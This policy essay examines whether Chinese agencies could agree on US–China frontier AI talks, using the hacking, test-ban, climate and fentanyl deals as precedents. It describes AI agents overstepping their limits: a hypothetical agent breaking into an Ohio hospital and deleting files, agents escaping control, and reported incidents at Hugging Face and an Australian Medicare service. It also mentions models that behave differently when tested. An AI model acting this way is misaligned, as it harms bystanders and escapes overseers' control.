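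That official was Meng Jianzhu, who ran the Party commission above the police, the courts and the intelligence service. According to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015), he came as Xi's special envoy and met the FBI director and the national security adviser, among others. *US, China Hold Cyber Talks Before Xi's Visit* (Tiezzi, 2015) reported that, according to China's foreign ministry, his delegation came from the MPS, the MSS, the justice ministry and the CAC. The ministry did not mention the PLA, although all five indicted men were PLA officers.

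On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Xi had told chief executives much the same three days earlier, according to Fortune's *Evidence of China's state-supported hacking grows* (2015). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* describes this as the first time China had appeared to accept the American distinction between spying for national security and spying for companies. The wording left a large loophole, since anyone who stole a design from a defence contractor could claim a military purpose. The two governments also agreed to hold regular talks on cybercrime, which China's police minister co-chaired, and to open a hotline for urgent requests. The hotline makes this deal the nearest precedent for the AI incident channel.

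Intrusions fell, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 hacking groups that the American security company believed to be in China or to support Chinese interests. It counts 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. The monthly figure dropped from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) put the fall at 90% over two years. FireEye still saw 13 of the groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

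FireEye could see only some networks, and an expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* thought the sample was too small to show a trend. More skilful hackers might also have escaped notice. Still, MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that intelligence officials had also quietly said Chinese cyberattacks had fallen, so the decline was probably real.

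The cause of the change in PLA hacking is harder to establish. *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace* (Mattis, December 2015) offers three possible explanations. The PLA might have been giving up commercial theft because it did little to prepare soldiers for war. Commanders might have been stopping their soldiers from hacking for companies and local officials on the side. Or Xi might have handed the work to the MSS, which would be the worst case for Washington because MSS hackers were harder to catch.

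Later evidence points mostly to the MSS. The *Washington Post* reported that autumn that the PLA had cut back its hacking while the MSS carried on, according to a summary in the Benton Institute's *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry*. In December 2018 the United States charged two men with hacking in association with the MSS. They had allegedly broken into firms that manage other companies' computers, and through them reached victims in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this violated the 2015 commitment. A month earlier, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency had told Reuters that China was breaking the deal, but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was signed.

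Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop hacking and only tried to avoid getting caught. Or it may have decided that the deal had nothing more to offer once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Both could be partly right, but the reports of MSS activity in 2015 predate Trump's tariffs, which favours the first explanation.

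The PLA, which Washington had caught hacking, was absent from the talks but changed its conduct anyway, probably because Xi was already reorganising it. At the end of 2015 he moved its hackers into a new Strategic Support Force, where their role was more military. The MSS, which took part in the talks, seems to have taken over the PLA's earlier hacking work.

### The nuclear test ban, 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Dozens of countries negotiated it in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, and the five recognised nuclear powers also held weekly consultations among themselves. China's foreign ministry led its side under the disarmament ambassador Sha Zukang. China's weapons designers and military had good reason to object, because China had carried out only about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. According to the Carnegie Endowment for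 International Peace's *Chinese Reactions to the Indian and Pakistani Tests*, the PLA gave the foreign ministry technical evidence in 1996 that the treaty would harm China's security. A PLA senior colonel explained that the military still needed tests to make its warheads safer and more capable.

The weapons establishment was represented on the delegation. COSTIND, the defence science and industry commission, which was then under tight military control, sent a team headed by General Qian Shaojun. Another COSTIND officer, Senior Colonel Zou Yunhua, took part in the meetings on seismic detection and on-site inspections, according to her biography in *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (Zou 1999). COSTIND also persuaded the foreign ministry to accommodate some of the PLA's concerns.

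China's demands in Geneva suggest what those concerns were. According to the Acronym Institute, China wanted the treaty to permit "peaceful" nuclear explosions, but dropped this demand in June 1996 in return for a possible review later. Zou's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* reports that, to the end, China wanted protection against abuse of on-site inspections and wanted the treaty to take legal effect only once every country capable of testing had joined.

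China's leadership made the final decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after a central task group had collected the agencies' views. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, attribute much of that decision to foreign pressure. Japan had frozen grants to China over its nuclear tests, and neighbours such as Kazakhstan had protested. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. It held its own last test in July, announced a moratorium and signed the treaty in September.

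The order to stop testing was specific, and seismometers in other countries could detect a large explosion. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016), Sha said that China alone has 12 of the treaty's monitoring stations. But the treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, notes that inspectors therefore cannot visit a suspected test site, though the monitoring data remain useful for checking an allegation.

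*Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider 2026) quotes a US government statement that China has held nuclear explosive tests, prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tons, and disguised them. China denies this. The test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at the time in question, but its network is built to detect blasts of about 500 tons and above, so it could have missed a smaller test. The Acronym Institute reported in the 1990s that China would prefer a limit in the hundreds of tons if the treaty allowed small explosions. If the US account is right, the PLA gave up its large tests but secretly kept roughly the exception its negotiators had wanted.

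Sha's interview also suggests that negotiators may not know their own government's position. In 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it for 25 years or indefinitely. Sha had worked with the Americans for almost three years toward an indefinite extension. When he reached New York, he learned that Beijing had switched to 25 years without his knowledge. He says he persuaded his superiors at the last minute to support the indefinite extension. This is his own account, given more than twenty years later, and it flatters him, but a diplomat is unlikely to invent being unaware of his own government's position.

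### Climate, where the planners led

The planning agency (NDRC) led on climate for years before the two countries agreed on anything important. In March 2009 its vice-chair, Xie Zhenhua, was in Washington as China's top climate negotiator, after more than a year of unofficial talks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2009). In a HuffPost article, the China scholar Kerry Brown called the NDRC the "overlord" of climate decisions. It wrote the five-year plans and consulted the ministries for finance, trade, farming and transport before settling a position. It also had a large say over energy prices and power plants, so Xie came from an agency that could act on what he told the Americans.

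ChinaFile's *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact* reports that Xie's team held several months of quiet talks with the Americans before Xi and Obama announced their targets in Beijing in November 2014. China intended its carbon emissions to peak around 2030, and the United States promised to cut its emissions 26 to 28% below 2005 levels by 2025. In Dialogue Earth's *Climate targets will drive sustainable development, says China's chief climate negotiator*, Xie stresses that each country chose its own target. That made agreement within the Chinese government much easier, because the NDRC never had to defend a target that foreigners had set.

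The planners also saw a benefit for China. Their climate research centre suggested investing some of China's foreign exchange reserves in American clean energy, according to Dialogue Earth's *US-China joint climate projects can help raise sights of global deal*. Two more presidential statements followed within two years, which China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021) credits with helping the Paris climate agreement take effect early.

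Even the NDRC could not speak for everyone. Late in 2014 Beijing gave the provinces the power to approve coal-fired power plants, and approvals jumped the next year, until the central planners told many provinces to delay or cancel plants. Outsiders could follow this fairly well, though slowly, through energy statistics and satellites. In 2015 China's statisticians added hundreds of millions of tons to their estimate of the coal the country burned in 2012.

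The arrangement weakened, but quarrels between Chinese agencies had little to do with it. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris agreement. In 2018 Beijing moved climate policy from the NDRC to a new environment ministry with less power over energy, though Xie later returned as special envoy. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. The talks resumed a few months later. In January 2025 Trump ordered a second withdrawal from Paris.

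China kept building wind and solar power throughout the climate talks, but the talks' effect is hard to assess because cleaner energy also suited the NDRC's plans for industry and for importing less fuel. The negotiations probably helped both leaders announce targets that their officials already thought achievable.

### Fentanyl, where the police led

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, was involved in more than 70,000 American deaths a year at its peak. The police ministry (MPS) leads China's response, and its minister chairs a narcotics commission that brings together more than thirty government departments. The police can arrest traffickers, but they need the health and drug regulators to ban a new substance, and the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and customs to control exports of the chemicals used to make it.

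Xi gave an unusually clear order in December 2018, when he promised Trump in Buenos Aires that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class. Until then China had banned 25 of them one by one, so a chemist could slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the new version legally. Three agencies announced the class ban on 1 April 2019, and it took effect a month later. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States then almost stopped.

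Chinese sellers switched to supplying fentanyl ingredients to criminal groups in Mexico, which made the drug themselves. Many of these chemicals have legitimate uses, and Chinese police often had no crime to investigate when they found someone selling an unrestricted one.

Other disputes kept interrupting police cooperation. In 2020 the United States put an MPS forensic institute on a trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing complained that Washington was punishing its partner. In August 2022 China suspended counternarcotics cooperation in the same announcement that stopped the climate talks. Cooperation resumed in November 2023, when the Biden administration took the institute off the blacklist, and a joint working group met in Beijing two months later. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of 20% on Chinese goods over fentanyl, then halved them after meeting Xi in South Korea. Within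 two weeks MOFCOM and four other agencies required licences for exports of 13 chemicals to North America.

China kept Xi's 2018 promise on fentanyl by banning the whole class of fentanyl drugs within five months, but Americans kept dying from fentanyl made with Chinese chemicals. An opinion piece on Fox News counts four promises by Xi on fentanyl, in 2016, 2018, 2023 and 2025, and concludes that he broke them all. That conclusion is wrong about 2018 but easier to defend as a complaint about results.

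Americans can read China's drug laws but cannot easily see whether police in Hubei enforce them. Overdose deaths began falling sharply in 2023, and the drug researchers Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues suggested in *Science* in January 2026 that a fentanyl shortage was part of the reason, and that Chinese controls on ingredients might have contributed to the shortage. If so, Chinese police did more than their critics noticed, but even specialists had to infer this from what was happening to drug users in North America.

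### The nuclear talks of November 2023

On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart of the US State Department met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, in Washington for the two governments' first arms control talks in almost five years. The Americans asked for more openness about China's growing nuclear arsenal and proposed practical ways to reduce the risk of war. American officials later said that China had not given them a substantive reply. Beijing suspended the talks in July 2024 in response to US arms sales to Taiwan. Neither these talks nor the Geneva AI talks of May 2024 had a second session.

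Sheehan suggested Sun's department as an alternative leader for the AI talks. The department could not tell the Americans how many missiles China planned to build, or order the PLA to announce its launches, and published accounts of the meeting do not mention any PLA officers. But a better delegation would probably have changed little, because there is no sign that Xi wanted an agreement. Beijing's position, which Sha also gave Heilmann, is that the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger arsenals.

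Two months after the suspension of talks, China notified Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The PLA can evidently warn the United States when its leaders want it to, even when no talks are under way.

| | Hacking, 2015 | Test ban, 1996 | Climate, from 2014 | Fentanyl, from 2018 | Nuclear talks, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who led for China? | Meng Jianzhu, the Party's security chief | Foreign ministry | NDRC, later a special envoy | Police | Foreign ministry |
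| Was the agency that had to change there? | MSS yes, PLA apparently not | Yes, through COSTIND | NDRC yes, provinces no | Police yes, other regulators only at times | No sign of the PLA |
| What had the leader ordered? | No commercial theft, in general terms | No more test explosions | Emissions to peak around 2030 | A ban on the whole class of drugs | Nothing known |
| Could foreigners observe compliance? | Partly, on victims' networks | Yes, except for small explosions | Mostly, but slowly | New laws yes, enforcement poorly | There was nothing to observe |
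| What ended or weakened it? | MSS took over; trade war | Treaty not in force; alleged small tests | US withdrawals; Taiwan | Switch to ingredients; Taiwan; sanctions and tariffs | Taiwan arms sales |

### What carries over to AI

Xi's public statements on AI are much closer to his general promise about hacking than to his order on fentanyl. Drug regulators could write a ban on "fentanyl-type drugs" because they could define the term by chemical structure. The CAC and the MIIT have no similar starting point for writing a rule on "human control". If Xi ordered every developer to report an AI agent's escape within a day, the two agencies could start drafting the rule almost immediately.

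China could still make a simple promise even though the CAC and the PLA did not appear publicly in the September 2026 talks. The PLA seems to have cut its commercial hacking without attending Meng's talks. Their absence would matter more when negotiating detailed terms. The test ban required people like Zou who understood how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, and an incident channel would require people who can tell a dangerous agent from a badly written program. A tester on the delegation could also spot a practical objection while the text could still be changed.

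When a promise is narrow, the harmful activity tends to continue in a form the promise doesn't cover. After the People's Liberation Army stopped stealing trade secrets, the Ministry of State Security continued to steal them, and after China banned fentanyl, traders sold the chemicals used to make it. If China agreed not to release models that help people design pathogens, a developer could still keep such a model for its own researchers, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI would not cover that use. American companies could do the same, so the problem is as much the wording of promises as Chinese good faith.

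Beijing can also easily suspend work that depends on regular contact. The 2019 fentanyl ban stayed in force when Beijing froze police cooperation, and the moratorium on large nuclear tests has not required meetings. An AI incident channel is more vulnerable because it works only if someone answers. It is most likely to fail in a crisis over Taiwan, when a misunderstanding about a military AI system would be most dangerous.

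Unwritten promises have caused trouble before, which is a bad sign for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. In September 1997 China's foreign minister gave a private verbal pledge to stop selling anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran. Gill and Medeiros found that by 1999 American and Chinese officials seemed to disagree about what it covered. China put a separate pledge, on nuclear assistance to Iran, in writing, and got access to American nuclear technology in return. Even with that written pledge, Chinese officials described one reactor sale as suspended while the Americans called it halted, but the projects that most worried American officials did stop.

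### What does not carry over

All of China's nuclear tests took place at one site under one chain of command, but private companies build its frontier models, so an order from Xi has to pass through regulators and then through managers who may not like it. Fentanyl is a better comparison, though AI is easier to monitor. The police have to watch thousands of chemical traders, many of them small, whereas only a few companies can train a frontier model and the CAC knows who they are. But those companies also have friends in government, and the head of DeepSeek has had a meeting with Xi, which no seller of fentanyl ingredients would get.

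AI also changes much faster than the subjects of these agreements. Negotiators spent two and a half years on the test ban, but what counts as a nuclear explosion has not changed in the thirty years since. A list of dangerous models would be out of date by the time two governments agreed on it, just as chemists kept making drugs that were not on China's list of 25 banned ones. The class ban solved that problem for fentanyl because related drugs share a structure. Nobody has found an equally stable way to define a dangerous model. A limit on the computing power used in training, for example, would miss a later model that could do the same things with less computing power.

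The two countries also don't yet agree on some basic rules. In 2015 China denied stealing trade secrets but accepted that such theft was wrong. China's commerce ministry, by contrast, defends distillation as a neutral technique, so an agreement to stop it would be difficult to negotiate.

The biggest difference between AI and earlier arms control is what inspectors can observe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept. Under a 1987 treaty, for instance, inspectors could tell permitted missiles from banned ones by measuring their neutron emissions. No instrument can show in the same way that a model is safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains why this could prevent a deal. With some risks, a country that complied alone would fall behind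 without making anyone much safer, so neither country would want to comply first unless it could check on the other.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* concludes that Washington should talk but not accept formal limits. It cites the Soviet Union, which signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also advises against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. The hacking case somewhat supports this caution, because the United States took about three years to bring its main charges against the MSS's hackers.

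But the same case shows that some kinds of cheating can be detected without inspectors. FireEye could count Chinese break-ins because they happened on other people's networks. An AI agent that attacked a foreign company would also leave evidence on that company's network, as the one that reached Hugging Face did. If an agent escaped its controls but stayed inside a Chinese data centre, the Americans would probably know only if China told them.

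## How much agreement inside Beijing does each possible outcome need?

China could open an incident channel with the United States, or compare methods for testing models, even if most of its agencies were indifferent. Limits on training or releasing models would require nearly every agency to accept both the policy and the reason for it. The table lists five possible outcomes roughly in order of difficulty.

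| Outcome | Who must act | What China would reveal | Who could block it | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | CAC, a duty office, the company involved | That an incident happened, and enough detail to contain it | MSS; a company or province that doesn't report | A narrow mandate, and carrying out |
| Exchange of testing methods | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other testers | How it tests, but not the scores | MSS over cyber tests; MIIT if Washington wants results | A narrow mandate |
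| Joint steps against misuse | MPS, CAC, developers | Suspects, their accounts and their methods | MSS and PLA over hacking; MIIT and NDRC over open models | Wording, mandate and carrying out |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Xi and the PLA | Nothing for a statement; command procedures for a rule | PLA officers, by interpreting it loosely | Wording for a statement; Xi's mandate and carrying out for a rule |
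| Limits on training or release | Almost every agency, plus provinces and companies | Computing power, chips and models' abilities | Any of the economic or security agencies | All four kinds |

The top of the order is debatable. The incident channel is the easiest outcome to announce, and the two governments have already done so, but using it in an emergency would be harder than sending a few scientists to a workshop on testing.

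### The incident channel

China and the United States already have emergency telephone lines, but these have often failed when they were needed. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, points out that American calls went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. The line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Officials on these lines also lack the expertise to explain what an AI system has done.

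Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, propose a separate civilian channel. China's foreign ministry (MFA) and internet regulator (CAC) would host it jointly, or the CAC would lead. The State Department would represent the United States, with technical help from the testing centre CAISI. Elmgren and Koh wrote before China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the trade talks, so He Lifeng's staff and the US Treasury may now have a stronger claim to run the channel.

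Their design would require little from the other Chinese agencies. Warnings would be voluntary and factual, and neither side would use the line to assign blame or exchange intelligence. The intelligence service (MSS) could probably accept this, because China would not have to name the software flaw an AI agent had used. But because calls would be voluntary, any agency that objected to one could delay it until it was no longer useful.

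They also want the two sides to exchange routine messages between emergencies. In a broader proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Elmgren and Sarah Godek recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the two navies' regular safety talks. The two governments would use it to agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for warnings, and review each incident afterwards. The definitions are the most urgent part, as a worked example shows.

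### A hypothetical incident: the hospital break-in

*This incident is hypothetical.* A company in Hangzhou runs an AI agent that maintains computer networks. Its engineers discover that the agent, without being told to, has used a flaw in remote-access software to enter the network of an Ohio hospital. It is deleting files there to make room for its own work, and the hospital has begun to postpone operations.

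1. **The company, 9 a.m. in Beijing.** China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. An ordinary network operator has four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office, according to the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. But the rules define an incident by harm to an operator's networks or data that hurts "the country, society, and economy", which presumably means China's. The company's own network is working perfectly. Its lawyers could decide that it has nothing to report, and the warning might stop there.

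2. **The province, by 1 p.m.** Suppose the company reports anyway, perhaps because the rules allow lighter penalties for those who act promptly. The provincial office then has to grade the incident. Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025) explains that the office has one hour to inform the national CAC if the incident is "major" or "particularly major". Examples of the highest grade, in CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents*, include a leak of more than 100 million personal records and direct losses above 100 million yuan. One hospital in Ohio is nowhere near that. If provincial officials choose a lower grade, the one-hour deadline disappears.

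3. **The national CAC, by 2 p.m.** The CAC's engineers may still not know what went wrong, since the company has another 24 hours to explain the cause if it cannot do so at once. The police want to know whether there is a suspect. The MSS may want to protect the flaw. Incidents involving state secrets follow separate guidelines, so an argument over secrecy could take the case out of this procedure altogether.

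4. **The leadership, some time that afternoon or later.** Cai Qi oversees the CAC, while He Lifeng leads the dialogue with the Americans. Either might want to hear from the other, or from Xi, before approving a call. The reporting rules set no deadline for this step and do not mention telling foreign governments.

5. **Washington, where it was 1 a.m. when the national CAC heard.** The caller needs a number that somebody answers at night, and that person needs to know how to reach CAISI, the FBI and the hospital. Neither government has announced who will do this.

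The company's report could therefore reach the national regulator within five hours, provided everyone counted a foreign hospital as a victim and treated the case as serious. No published rules cover what happens after that.

Chinese officials would also have to decide whether the incident is serious enough for the channel. According to EconoTimes, Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, but neither side has defined "serious". Elmgren and Koh suggest covering events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. The Ohio break-in endangers patients, but a response at one hospital may not be large-scale. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* gives a broader test, which also considers whether countries need to coordinate to stop the problem spreading and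 counts near misses that reveal a danger to others. The break-in would probably pass that test, because the agent could enter other hospitals through the same flaw.

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued a guide to generative AI emergencies in September 2025 that sorts incidents into ten types. The guide grades them by the importance of the affected service and data, the business losses and the harm to society, according to MLex (2025). A Chinese official could use the guide to describe the break-in, but would still have to guess whether an American would call it serious.

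The two governments also have no agreed procedure for responding. Washington might ask the company to switch off the agent, demand its logs or ask to examine the model. Beijing might ask for the hospital's evidence in return. The duty officers would have to negotiate all this while the agent was still running.

The hospital's security contractor may meanwhile have traced the intrusion to China, and the FBI may suspect the MSS. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that a technical event could look like an attack. Elmgren and Koh propose handling clearly hostile state acts elsewhere, which makes sense once investigators know what happened. In the first few hours they would not know, and a rule that excluded every suspected attack would stop the Americans from using the line when they most needed to ask about the intrusion.

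Slow warnings are a problem outside China too. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The magazine *Information Age* reported that the government of Australia, an American ally, did not hear about it until September.

### Exchanging testing methods

A workshop on testing would need permission from the top leadership and the cooperation of a few laboratories. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting with such a workshop and compares the tests to crash tests for cars. Two carmakers can agree on the speed of a crash test without sharing their designs.

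Shanghai AI Laboratory is an obvious participant. Jack Clark of Anthropic has said its results on extreme risks resemble his company's, so the two sides would have similar findings to discuss. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be a more awkward choice because, as the Asia Society's analysts note, it has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025.

The agreement needed also depends on the subject. The analysts think chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subjects for an early technical exchange, because neither government wants weapons knowledge to spread. Cyber tests are more sensitive. Under the American executive order of June 2026, even the benchmark used to decide which models count as dangerous is secret, because publishing it could reveal something about the government's own hacking and defences. The MSS could make the same objection to sharing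 a Chinese cyber test. A sensible first workshop might therefore leave out hacking, even though it is the danger the two governments have discussed most.

None of this requires the industry ministry (MIIT) to believe that AI could escape human control. The ministry would have to become involved if the Americans asked for safety scores, some of which may not exist. A column in Jewish World Review, citing Concordia AI, reports that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year.

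### Acting together against misuse

Joint action against criminals suits the police ministry (MPS), which already investigates fraud and hacking. The proposals in Xiao's article include compatible watermarks for AI-generated material and cooperation against AI-enabled fraud. The MPS and the CAC could do much of that with help from the companies.

Cooperation becomes harder when police need to share data about individual users. If a gang used a Chinese chatbot to write malware, American investigators would want the gang's account records and prompts. Chinese police might ask for the same data on Uyghur activists abroad whom Beijing calls terrorists and Washington does not. Common wording matters more here than in a testing workshop, because the definition of "terrorist" would determine whose data a company hands over.

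Xiao's other ideas would restrict more than criminals. Xiao suggests that the two governments identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities using AI. If both countries put attacks on hospitals and power grids on such a list, their own hackers would presumably have to stay out of those systems too. The MSS and the PLA would then be giving up possible targets, and either could oppose the list without publicly giving that reason.

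Open-weight models cause a different problem, because a developer can't cut off a gang that has already downloaded one by closing its account. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, would let experts discuss how to secure such models but would not press China to restrict them. This avoids a fight with the MIIT and the planning agency (NDRC), but leaves a large gap in any promise to keep powerful models away from criminals.

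American officials have floated a less demanding arrangement in which laboratories in both countries would "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Beijing's agencies would have little to agree on beyond whether Chinese companies may talk to American ones. The Center, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, considers self-policing insufficient after this year's incidents.

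### Keeping humans in military decisions

A rule on military AI needs agreement from fewer agencies than any other outcome here. It depends on the military, which answers only to Xi, and does not need the support of the NDRC or the CAC.

A statement needs much less agreement inside Beijing than a rule does. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that China and the United States each already wanted humans in control of nuclear weapons, so in Lima in 2024 they negotiated only when and how to announce their positions. The two governments could produce another statement about military AI in the same way, without any officer changing a procedure.

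Bessent suggested a more demanding outcome on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the exchange covered weapons, PLA officers would have to explain who approves a target and how long that person has to decide, and they would be as reluctant to do so as American officers.

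Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world, such as drones and uncrewed ships, to existing defence channels. Those channels have the right officers, but adding AI to their agenda would not remove the 48-hour notice requirement or make China answer during a dispute over Taiwan.

### Limiting training or release

Limits would affect almost every agency discussed here. If the two countries capped the computing power used to train a model, the NDRC would have to stop some data centres from taking part in training, and the MIIT would have to check what companies were doing. The science ministry would want an exception for research. The PLA and the MSS would probably want their own models left out, and Washington would ask how many such models existed.

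Agreement on the danger matters much more for limits on AI models than for a hotline. A company that holds back a model loses customers every month. If MIIT officials thought the threat was imaginary, they would have a reason to approve every exception the company requested, while still telling Xi that the limit was in force.

China has publicly described conditions for discussing such rules. CAP cites a post by CCTV, the state broadcaster, that many observers read as a signal before the September talks. In it, CCTV asked the Americans to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition, and to show that any rules would bind American companies too. CCTV also mentioned jointly testing, and possibly regulating, capabilities that could do serious harm. The post cannot commit the MIIT, but it suggests that the subject was not forbidden.

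CAP thinks the condition about American companies is already partly met. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. Beijing could reply that neither is a federal rule on which models a company may train.

The American side may be the larger obstacle for now. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An official in Beijing could justify inaction the same way, by saying that the Americans won't pause. The R Street Institute opposes enforceable limits whatever China does, because other countries could catch up with American companies that accepted them.

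### What should the dialogue take up first?

At a Brookings event in early October, three specialists argued for starting small. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would first share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. That would suit Beijing's divided agencies, because a public incident has fewer secrets for the MSS to protect. Chinese and American experts could discuss the Hugging Face case without anyone in Beijing having to release a file. But officials could also discuss old, public incidents indefinitely and never report a new one.

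Matt Sheehan wants technical exchange that doesn't require either country to restrain itself in return for restraint by the other. His examples are quite ambitious technically: measuring the risk of loss of control, testing models that behave differently when they realise they are under test, and building test environments that a model cannot escape. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt his word "parallel" for this approach, in which each country does what it thinks useful at home and tells the other about it. The NDRC would never have to defend a restriction set by foreigners. The climate targets were easier to accept for the same reason.

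James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong model at this stage. He argues that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He would discuss standards, principles and guidelines instead. His objection applies inside Beijing too, since the CAC and the MIIT would struggle to defend a common limit if they could not agree on what it measured.

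CAP would put loss of control first. Its report, published before the September round, proposed that the Americans open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and then ask whether China would consider ways to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI development when the danger requires it. It listed five results to aim for:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings;
- a narrow definition of a genuine security threat that would justify slowing down;
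- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public;
- a statement on loss of control by Trump and Xi.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a letter warning that AI development could outrun people's ability to control it. If they are right, CAP argues, a few years of confidence-building would be too slow. CAP also argues that the Party has a selfish reason to listen, because Beijing probably fears a reckless American laboratory more than its own companies.

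There is some evidence that Chinese experts would discuss loss of control with Americans. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe visiting China shortly before the May summit to make the American case on this risk, and conclude that there is a basis for structured talks. They met their hosts as private researchers, so the hosts did not need anything from the MIIT or the PLA.

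CAP and Sheehan disagree more about what expert talks should lead to than about their subject. Both want experts to discuss loss of control, and Sheehan's workshop on containing AI agents could start without any discussion of slowing development. CAP is right that the governments need to define a serious threat soon, because the incident channel can't work well without a threshold. But if crossing that threshold also obliged China to slow development, the NDRC and the MIIT would have good reason to dispute the definition, and the telephone line would be delayed until they settled it. It would be better to agree first on what triggers a call.

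### Is an order from Xi enough for a narrow deal?

There is a fairly strong case that China's agencies can agree on frontier AI risk for talks with the United States. China warned Washington before its 2024 missile test even though the arms control talks had stopped, and the PLA seems to have cut its commercial hacking without joining the negotiations. Chan values an official dialogue because it shows a "green light from the top". Once Xi approves an incident channel, the CAC can assign people to answer the phone, and no minister is likely to stop them. Xi could send Shanghai AI Laboratory to a workshop in much the same way.

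The opposing claim is that such deals will achieve little if the agencies involved don't believe in the danger. The hospital case partly supports this, because an engineer, a company lawyer and a provincial official must all treat the break-in as serious before anyone near Xi hears of it. Any of them could stop the warning without disobeying an order, by deciding that the order didn't apply. Elmgren and Koh also think a roughly shared view of the risk is the best protection against either government using the channel as a bargaining chip.

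Concern about AI emergencies is spreading in the Chinese system. Elmgren and Koh note that the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes an emerging broad consensus that China should prepare for them. Telling Americans about an AI emergency would be a further step beyond preparing for one at home.

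Whether an order is enough depends mostly on how much judgment it leaves to the people below. Under an order to "report serious AI incidents", a provincial official has to decide what is serious, and he has reasons to decide that nothing is. If the order covered every case in which an AI agent entered a foreign network without permission, he would know he had to pass the report on, even if he privately thought the danger was nonsense. Officials in Beijing would then know about the incident, but they would still have to decide how much to tell Washington.

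Xi probably doesn't need to convince his agencies to get the channel or testing workshops, as long as he gives them specific instructions and someone checks that they follow them. The case for needing to convince them is much stronger for limits on training, where companies would keep asking for exceptions and officials would have to keep refusing. The same problem applies to a military rule, because officers would decide for themselves what counts as human involvement.

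## How could an outsider tell whether the agencies agree?

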